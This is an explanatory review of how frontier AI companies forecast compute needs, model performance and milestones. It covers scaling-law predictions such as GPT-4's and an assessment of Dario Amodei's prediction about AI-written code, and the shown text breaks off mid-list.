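# How Frontier AI Companies Forecast Their Near-Term Future, and How Accurate the Forecasts Have Been

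## What counts as a forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main products are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Training and running these models takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". The companies decide how much compute to buy, what to train with it and when to release the result based on guesses about the next one to three years, such as how capable the next model will be, how many people will pay for it and what rivals will do. Some of these guesses are recorded in research papers, interviews, contracts, surveys and published scenarios, and enough time has passed to compare a fair number of them with what happened.

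### Why the companies have to forecast

A frontier AI company that underestimates demand mostly can't correct the mistake quickly, because it needs hardware in quantities that nobody keeps in stock, whereas a small software company can usually rent more servers the same week. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a 2025 analysis from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives rough waits for purchases of different sizes. Renting up to $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. At around $3 billion, the company needs a new data center (the building that houses, powers and cools the chips), which takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, it needs a very large data center and perhaps a power plant, which takes two to three years. At $300 billion, existing chip factories may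 not be able to fill the order, and a new factory takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year.

These are typical figures, and individual projects vary widely. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a data center for over 100,000 chips in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site is planned to take four to five years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a tracker that uses satellite images and permits, estimated in November 2026 that the largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation.

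Electrical equipment can take longer to obtain than the building takes to construct. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, slides from the International Energy Agency (IEA), listed gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines and memory chips among the bottlenecks, on a scale running up to six years. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's work, gives lead times of about five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for high-end memory. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also from 2026, the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

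Instead of forecasting, a company can grow in steps and check the results of each step before paying for the next. Epoch AI expects investors to do this. But the results come only after the hardware has arrived and the models have reached customers, so the company waits longer for them when the step is bigger. Someone who orders a turbine in 2026 for delivery in 2031 is buying power for models that nobody has designed yet. A company risks turning customers away if it orders too little and paying for idle machines if it orders too much. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed large compute contracts while facing these risks.

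### One sentence, four readings

Suppose the head of an AI company announces, "We will have a one-gigawatt data center by next year." (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) What would make this wrong depends on what kind of statement it is.

A statement that a data center will be in place next year may be a forecast. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of a widely used online textbook, defines forecasting as predicting the future "as accurately as possible, given all of the information available". If the statement is a forecast, the speaker is reporting what they expect, and a careful speaker would add a probability. If the data center isn't there next year, that counts against the forecast, but how much depends on the probability given.

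A statement about the future may be a goal, which OTexts defines as "what you would like to have happen". A manager can reasonably set a target the team has a 30 percent chance of hitting, because people work harder towards it or because getting most of the way would still be worth a lot. Missing such a target is not evidence of bad judgment. According to the textbook, though, managers too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic, so even the manager doesn't know whether the chance of success was 30 percent or 3 percent.

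If the company has signed the contracts, the sentence describes a commitment, and the company owes money whether or not anyone wants the computing power. The contract is partly a forecast, but it is limited evidence of what the company expects. Suppose the data center costs $10 billion, and the company would lose $30 billion in business without it if demand arrives. Then ordering it makes sense at any probability of demand above one in three, so an outsider can't tell from the contract whether the company thought demand was 40 percent likely or 95 percent likely.

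The last possibility is a sales statement, made to persuade an investor, a customer or a possible recruit. It may be sincere, but it would sound the same if the speaker privately thought the prediction had a 20 percent chance of coming true.

Announcements are often several of these at once, and the readings also affect one another. A confident prediction can attract the money that makes it come true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls this reflexivity. (Language models drafted most of this review from RAND, an American policy research organization, and the researchers checked and revised it.) Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady exponential rate. Chipmakers came to plan around it, and Gordon Moore described the result as "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In AI, the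 biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, so their spending is not independent evidence for those predictions. Sarma and colleagues add that a firm may spend simply to keep a competitor from getting there first.

### Settling a forecast, and reading a date

To score a forecast, someone has to decide whether it came true. Forecasters call this resolution, and they try to set the rules for it in advance. In the gigawatt example, the rule has to state which power figure counts, who measures it and on what day. Operators fill data centers with servers gradually, as the IEA points out, and at first they often have a bigger grid connection than they can use. So on the last day of the year, the site might have a one-gigawatt connection and draw a fifth of that. If people write the rule afterward, each side will choose the figure that supports its view.

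A forecast's lead time is the time between when it is made and when it resolves. (In the title of Epoch AI's analysis, "lead time" has the meaning builders use, the wait between order and delivery.) Accuracy at one lead time is weak evidence of accuracy at another. In November, most of the evidence about December is already available, so a correct forecast made then deserves much less credit than the same forecast made three years earlier.

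One person can honestly give two different years as forecasts for the same event. Suppose an engineer thinks a project has a 30 percent chance of finishing in 2027, 25 percent in 2028, 15 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030 and 20 percent later or never. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027. The median is the date by which the project has a 50 percent chance of being finished. It falls in 2028, because the chances add up to 55 percent by the end of that year. Projects can slip by many years but can't finish much before the earliest feasible date, so the median usually comes later than the mode.

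This matters when the forecast year ends and the event hasn't happened. If the engineer said "2027, most likely" and the project is unfinished at the end of 2027, the engineer had given that outcome a 70 percent chance, so it hardly refutes the forecast. The miss would count for somewhat more if 2027 had been the engineer's median. For a group, the median is the middle answer, and the individual answers can vary very widely.

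### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained on only about half of the occasions when the forecaster gave a probability of 80 percent or more. Rain was more common when the forecaster gave higher probabilities, which shows some skill, but the high probabilities were much too high.

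Calibration isn't enough by itself. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gets close to 0 and 100 percent when the evidence justifies it. Brier's score measures both qualities at once. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Full confidence in the right answer scores 0, full confidence in the wrong one scores 1, and "50 percent" scores 0.25 whatever happens. For a set of questions one takes the average. (Brier's own version added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice as large as modern ones.) In a worked example of ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the forecaster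 scored 0.095 on the modern scale. Saying "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.21.

The squaring has a purpose: it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster really believes that an event has probability q but announces p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Forecasters can't change the last term. The first term is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so reporting a number above or below their real estimate makes their expected score worse. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the system by announcing only certainties would be "fooling nobody but himself".

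Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, estimate the chance that a company will release its next model by 30 June. Ada says 80 percent and Ben says 60 percent. Suppose also that the real chance is 60 percent (nobody could know this in practice), so Ben is exactly right and Ada is overconfident. If the model comes out by then, Ada gets the better score, 0.04 to Ben's 0.16. If it doesn't, Ben gets the better score, 0.36 to Ada's 0.64. On a single question like this one, Ada therefore has a 60 percent chance of outscoring Ben, even though her forecast is worse.

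Asking more questions fixes this. Suppose Ada and Ben each give the same probability as before on ten separate questions of the same kind, and six of the ten events happen. Ada's average score is 0.28 and Ben's is 0.24. The chance that luck would put Ada ahead is about 17 percent after ten questions, about 5 percent after fifty, and between 1 and 2 percent after a hundred.

Those percentages assume that the questions are independent, which in AI they often are not. Ten questions that all depend on whether one company ships one model on time are closer to one question than to ten. It also makes no sense to compare Ada's average score on easy questions with Ben's on hard ones. A fair comparison uses forecasts on the same questions, made at the same lead time, and preferably includes a simple baseline, such as a forecaster who always says "30 percent".

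Most public statements about AI include no probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. One can still check whether they came true and whether a speaker's errors tend to run in the same direction. Forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's revenue, can be checked for calibration if they are given as ranges. About 80 percent of outcomes should fall inside the ranges that a forecaster calls 80 percent likely.

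### Why dates for AGI have no score yet

The most famous forecasts in the field are dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Nobody can use them to rank today's forecasters because, as Sarma and colleagues explain, AGI is a one-time event that hasn't occurred. Predictions whose deadlines have passed were wrong, but most of them were informal and had vague targets. The review cites an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which the experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". When AGI does arrive, it will provide only one result, as in the example where Ada beats Ben.

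It may not be clear when AGI has arrived, because definitions differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some surveys ask about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, and in some forecasting models, a system must match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. One system could meet the first standard years before the last. Forecasters also differ over whether AGI arrives when such a system first exists inside a company, when it is in wide use, or when it visibly changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

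Forecasting websites avoid this problem by writing exact criteria, but those criteria cover less than people usually mean by AGI. Narrower criteria are easier to meet, so the review suggests that the dates on these sites are too early for the broader idea.

Near-term questions have none of these problems. One example is "Will any AI model score above 90 percent on this benchmark by 31 December?", where a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing models. Such questions have definite answers within months, and forecasters can answer dozens of them a year. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy.

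A good record on those questions may not tell us much about how reliable someone's date for AGI is. Forecasting a benchmark result a year ahead largely requires reading a trend line and knowing who is about to release what, and forecasters soon find out how they did. A date for AGI depends on whether the trend lasts for many more years and whether current methods are enough to get there, and no past case settles either question. It is also unclear whom to trust in the meantime. Most AI researchers have no measured record as forecasters, and superforecasters, people with proven accuracy in tournaments mostly about world politics, usually lack expertise in AI. The review finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group, and in one large tournament the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of discussion.

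A bad record on one-year forecasts is probably more informative than a good one. Any forecast about the next ten years of AI includes a forecast about the next year, so someone whose one-year forecasts keep missing in the same direction has a reason to revise their ten-year forecast too.

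## Predicting a model's performance before training it: GPT-4 and later scaling laws

AI companies make their most exact forecasts about single training runs. Before spending months training a large model, a company trains a series of much smaller ones, plots how their performance improved with compute, and extends the trend to predict the large model's performance. When the large run ends, the company can check the forecast without dispute because the result is a number.

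### The curve

Training a language model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

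As compute grows, the loss tends to fall along a curve that researchers call a scaling law:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the compute that goes into training, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much. L₀ is the floor, the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The constant a is the removable error at one unit of compute, and b sets how fast it shrinks. With the made-up values L₀ = 1.7, a = 1.0 and b = 0.1, the curve runs like this:

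| Compute (units) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 2.49 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 2.33 | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.20 | 11.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 14.2% |
| No limit | 1.70 | 18.3% |

The last column is the geometric mean, which is what the loss measures. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining removable error. The first thousandfold increase therefore lowers the loss by 0.5, and the next lowers it by only 0.25.

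To make a forecast, a company estimates L₀, a and b from its small runs, then plugs in the compute of the large run. The floor, L₀, is hard to estimate because it lies far below any loss the small runs reach. Suppose a researcher has only the runs at 1, 10 and 100 units, and the last measurement is 0.01 too high. The curve through those three points has a floor of about 1.89 instead of 1.7. At 100,000 units it predicts a loss of 2.08 instead of 2.02, an error six times as large as the original one. Real fits use more runs, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

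In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their scaling laws that developers with more compute should use it mostly to build bigger models, and increase the amount of training text much more slowly. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. By then, developers had made the expensive mistake of training several large models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to count and how to set the learning rate. These details matter most in small models.

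In their own experiments, Lourie and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied the training settings. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. It appeared clearly at 64 combinations and became accurate only at 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. A forecast may therefore fail because the small models were poorly tuned, even if the large model follows a regular trend.

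### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of the method at a frontier company. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form above to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, using none of that run's partial results. On the published graph, GPT-4's loss falls on the curve.

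OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to a useful skill. HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming problems, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. From models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm is there because it shows progress that an ordinary score hides. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is well ahead of one that solves it once in a thousand, though both would look like failures on a normal test. But someone has to see at least one success to estimate the rate, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. The report shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It was nearly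 as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Larger models had been getting worse at it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended the trend would have been wrong.

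This result is impressive but narrow. The loss forecast covers one run, and the coding forecast covers only the part of one benchmark where small models already had some success. The report gives no advance prediction of the jump on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. OpenAI had also worked to make the model predictable by building methods that behave the same way across sizes, because adjusting the training settings by trial and error was impractical at full size. Outsiders learned of the forecast together with the result, and a company would have had less reason to publish a forecast that missed.

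Marin, an open project, has since made a similar loss forecast for its Delphi family of models. The documentation page for one of them, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, describes the forecast, which the developers registered in advance. They predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2 percent, using 300 times less compute than that model needed. Anyone can download the models and check the fit.

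### Why ability is harder to predict than loss

Customers care about what a model can do, not about its loss. For several reasons, a smooth fall in loss doesn't produce a smooth rise in ability.

One is that many tasks have a threshold. Suppose a math problem takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves about 1 percent of such problems. At 90 percent per step it solves 12 percent, and at 98 percent it solves 67 percent. Steady improvement on the steps therefore barely changes the score for a long time, then raises it sharply. Marin reports this pattern in Delphi, where the smaller models' benchmark scores stay near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Its developers therefore forecast the probabilities first, then the score that models with such probabilities usually get.

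The way a benchmark is scored can also hide a trend. A multiple-choice score depends on how much probability the model puts on each wrong answer, as well as on the right one. If the right answer gets 35 percent, the model is correct when the three wrong answers get about 22 percent each, but incorrect when one of them gets 40 percent. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on wrong answers as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

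*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results from 46 tasks on which an earlier team had tested its models. ("Downstream" tasks are the ones people want a model for, as opposed to predicting text.) Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or followed no clear trend.

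I would not read the 39 percent as a hit rate for forecasts, though.

It counts tasks with a well-behaved trend, so a sudden jump counts as a failure even if a better method could have predicted it. The trends also depend on the experimental set-up. On a test called CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, where details such as the number of answer choices differed. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties.

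Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. Epoch AI tested compute-based predictions on past results and found that overall benchmark performance was moderately predictable, while performance on individual tasks was less predictable but still more predictable than chance. Prediction methods are also improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that learns to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve.

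*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the threshold problem using the Delphi models and GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. The largest Delphi model scores 25.9 percent. An ordinary scaling law fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its compute predicted a score 13 percentage points too low. Adding models with up to a tenth of its compute only reduced the error to 12 points. The smaller models score close to zero, so there is almost no trend to extend.

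The researchers gave the models help, such as part of a worked solution. With enough help even a small model gets some problems right, and its score rises smoothly with both the amount of help and the compute. The researchers fitted one formula to both, then set the help to zero to forecast the large model's unaided score. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score. In this case the help came from a second model, which had the solution in its prompt and influenced each word the small model chose. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method. The large models already existed, so these were forecasts of known results. The 21 points overstates the ordinary method's usual error, because the researchers picked cases where some models in a family scored zero and others didn't, which is where that method is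 weakest.

Changes in training data can also make these forecasts less reliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in ability. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on an apparently conflicting finding, that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but this holds only when the models learned from the same data. Companies change their data between generations, so last year's link between loss and ability may not hold for this year's model.

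Finally, a model's ability now also depends heavily on the training it gets after pre-training, when companies teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can shift scores substantially with no change in pre-training compute. It mattered less for exams in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after it.

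### Reinforcement learning has its own curve

Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as a correct answer. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this in its o3 model as in o1, the model before it. That figure comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who set out to find a scaling law for this stage. Since a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

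R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the success rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the rate rises. A model that starts at 20 percent, with a ceiling of 60 percent and B = 1, reaches 40 percent at C_mid, 52 percent at four times that compute and about 58 percent at sixteen times. At that point more compute would raise the rate very little, and the company would do better to look for a method with a higher ceiling.

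For the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) and extended it to 100,000. The run followed the curve closely, as did a larger model's run, which they forecast from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Three repeat runs of a shorter experiment gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, which roughly indicates the margin of error. The curves also helped the researchers choose between methods, because some that looked better early fell behind with more compute. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

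Khatri's team extrapolated to only two or roughly three times the compute, while OpenAI extrapolated a thousandfold and more. *How to scale RL*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, explains that the fit uses the early part of a training run to predict the later part, and describes this as very far from the pre-training laws. The formula also assumes a fixed starting model and fixed training data. A company that changes either has to run the early part again before it can make a forecast.

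The success rate in the main test was measured on math problems that the researchers had held back from the training set, so they closely resembled the ones the model practiced on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested other kinds of problem. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and extended them to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The predictions were good for math but unreliable for coding and planning. They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one that rises at a steady rate with each doubling of compute. The two were often almost impossible to tell apart up to step 200. After that, a model trained only on math stayed closer to the steady curve, while one trained on math and code flattened out, as the S-shaped curve had predicted for it. A company therefore can't tell from an excellent fit to the early data whether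 its model's performance is about to level off.

Longer extrapolations have worked in simpler settings. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained programs to play two video games and predicted results at up to a hundred times the compute. Elo scores, which rate players relative to one another as in chess, were much more predictable than average points per game. It is unclear how far this carries over to language models.

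### What the curves leave out

A scaling law predicts approximately what loss a company will get if it trains a particular kind of model in a particular way with a given amount of compute. It doesn't account for better training methods, which can greatly reduce the compute needed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of a model released in April, reports that over nine months Meta rebuilt its pre-training methods, fitted a scaling law to a series of small models, and found that it could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. On the made-up curve above, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the loss at 1,000 units from 2.20 to 2.10, so a forecast that was correct for the old methods would be 0.10 too high for the new ones.

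Once a new method exists, researchers can measure how good it is with small training runs. Meta plans to keep doing this with what Fortune (2026) describes as a "scaling ladder", where each generation of models validates the last before the company trains larger ones. But nobody has a scaling curve that predicts when researchers will find the next improvement.

The curves also don't cover customer demand, so a company can predict its next model's loss to within a percent and still not know how many people will pay for it. And if a company orders a data center years ahead, its methods and data will probably have changed by the time the site opens, which will have changed its curve too.

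These predictions also leave out competitors, so a model can perform exactly as its developer predicted and still disappoint because other companies' models have improved too. *Life After Llama* (2026) reports that Muse Spark was much more efficient than Meta's previous model but ranked fourth at release on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking.

### What companies keep private

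Even the GPT-4 report, which is unusually open about its forecasts, omits the details needed to repeat them. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The graphs give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for more capabilities before training future models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark describes "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning, but includes no forecast made beforehand to compare with the result. Meta also did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data.

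Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their scaling curves private. According to the 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues, developers now spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so a reliable set of curves is expensive to produce and would save a competitor a lot of money.

Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often these forecasts succeed. The published cases are mostly successes, and the failures cannot be counted. University researchers can test the method on open models, but those are far behind the frontier. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K, while GPT-4 scored 92 percent in 2023 (OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training). Only a few companies can know whether the curves still hold for the largest models.

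Outsiders also can't check whether an executive's confident statement about the next model is based on a scaling law. They mostly extrapolate trends in public results over time, using benchmark scores or the length of the tasks that models can complete. This lets them estimate when models will reach a given level, which a scaling law doesn't, but they have to assume that compute and methods will keep improving at the same pace.

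## Public predictions by company leaders: AI-written code and dates for AGI

Companies rarely publish their scaling curves, so most of the forecasts outsiders see are remarks by chief executives, and few include both a number and a deadline. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave both in March 2025 when he predicted how much code AI would soon write. That month, Anthropic also told the US government when it expected AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners. The deadline for the first prediction has passed, and the second is due within months.

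### What Amodei said about code

At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the moderator asked Amodei what AI would do to jobs. Amodei said of programming that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months." He added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" in which AI writes "essentially all of the code" (CFR transcript: *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

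The first part of Amodei's March 2025 prediction, for three to six months ahead, covers June to September 2025. The second part, for March 2026, is weaker because he said "may". He didn't predict in either part that programmers would lose their jobs. He expected them to keep deciding what to build, making new code work with existing code and judging whether a design was secure. He thought they would be more productive while AI still did those tasks badly.

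The grade depends on whose code he meant, which he didn't say, and on whether the 90 percent covers everything an AI writes or only what engineers keep. Programmers "merge" code when they add it to the shared files, or codebase, that a product runs on. Much of what an AI writes is never merged, such as a script to draw one chart or a failed first attempt. The share of lines an AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the value, since ten lines that fix a crashing training run can be worth more than a thousand that style a web page.

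### Code outside Anthropic

If Amodei meant all professional programming, he was wrong by a wide margin. In autumn 2025 The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, about the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production.

A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is poor evidence, but other sources gave similar numbers. Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals. On average they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That figure includes code that people wrote with help, so the share that AI wrote must be lower. Fortune (2026) gave 20 to 40 percent for most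 businesses other than Anthropic in January 2026. (Fortune also remembered the deadline as six to nine months, which is kinder to Amodei than what he said.)

AI wrote a larger share of the code at large AI developers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 50 percent of the company's new code in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, with engineers approving the result. Nobody has measured the share across the industry, so it is unclear how far others have caught up since.

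### Code at Anthropic

The prediction was more accurate if it applied only to Anthropic. In September 2025, at the end of the six months, Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

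Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, checked this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written that October. He concluded that AI wrote about 50 percent of the lines Anthropic merged, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. He thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if one also counts code that was useful once and thrown away. His estimate rests partly on private conversations with employees, so it is not a measurement either, but it fits the data Anthropic published later.

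Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits of percent before February 2025, when the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, as a research preview. By May 2026 the share was over 80 percent. Anthropic's leaders had been saying "90% or more" because they were including scripts and experimental code, according to a footnote. The 80 percent figure is somewhat low, because the company can't trace all of Claude's code and because other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remainder.

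The second part of the prediction, "essentially all" by March 2026, was not yet true of the company's merged code two months after that date, though it was true of some individuals. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months.

The best later figure comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an investor document for its planned stock market listing. Claude made over 90 percent of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to an account of the filing on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). "Contributions" may not be quite the same measure as merged lines.

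| Whose code | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most businesses | roughly 20–40% | no good figure | no good figure |
| Google, new code | 50% | 75% (April) | no figure |
| Anthropic, merged code | about 50% | over 80% (May) | over 90% |
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | perhaps near 90% | 90% or more | no separate figure |

In the third row, which is the fairest to both sides, the event took between 14 and 18 months instead of the predicted three to six. In October 2025, Greenblatt guessed nine to 15 months, which was much closer but may also have been a little early.

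Amodei gave no probability, so he has no Brier score. Greenblatt reads "three to six months" as implying a median of about four and a half months, and perhaps a 65 percent chance by the end of the sixth. With those numbers, Amodei would score 0.42 for the miss, compared with 0.25 for someone who had said 50 percent. Greenblatt had not expected the prediction to come true. He estimates that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning that he would have given the actual outcome about twice the probability Amodei did, but he hadn't published a forecast beforehand.

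### Lines and value

These figures are all based on lines of code. The LessWrong writer jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, marked Amodei's prediction "False in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines is not a relevant metric.

Suppose, for example, that an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. With AI, the engineer still produces the same 100 necessary lines, but the AI writes half of them. The AI also writes 400 lines of charts and small tools that nobody would have bothered with before. It has written 450 of the 500 lines, or 90 percent, but has made the necessary work only somewhat faster. Greenblatt guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90 percent of the code would be less than twice as productive.

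Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. In autumn 2025, when Claude was writing perhaps half of the merged code, employees reported that it sped them up by 20 to 40 percent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

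METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analyzed the speedup of Anthropic's researchers in July. Under one set of assumptions, it estimated a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. METR listed reasons why even this might be too high: AI code may be more than twice as wordy as human code, some of it may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code, and researchers may be producing some of it because it is fun. Anthropic put its overall research and development speedup "well short of" a factor of two. An engineer who writes code faster may still have to wait for a colleague to review it or for an experiment to finish.

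The Chinese report on the September data also says that engineers' daily output of code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The report is machine-written, and the number needs checking against the filing. If it is right, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, which suggests that lines of code are a poor measure of engineers' productivity. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that Google's Pichai similarly no longer considers the share of AI-written code a relevant measure, and that the company tracks productivity and quality instead.

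Amodei was therefore right that AI would write a growing share of code, but his date was too early, and that share turned out to matter less than it seemed to. A forecast that AI would make Anthropic's engineers twice as fast by a given month would have been more useful, though harder to grade.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's other prediction of March 2025 was in its recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. Greenblatt takes it apart in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI. The definition, from an essay Amodei published in 2024, has several parts:

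- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
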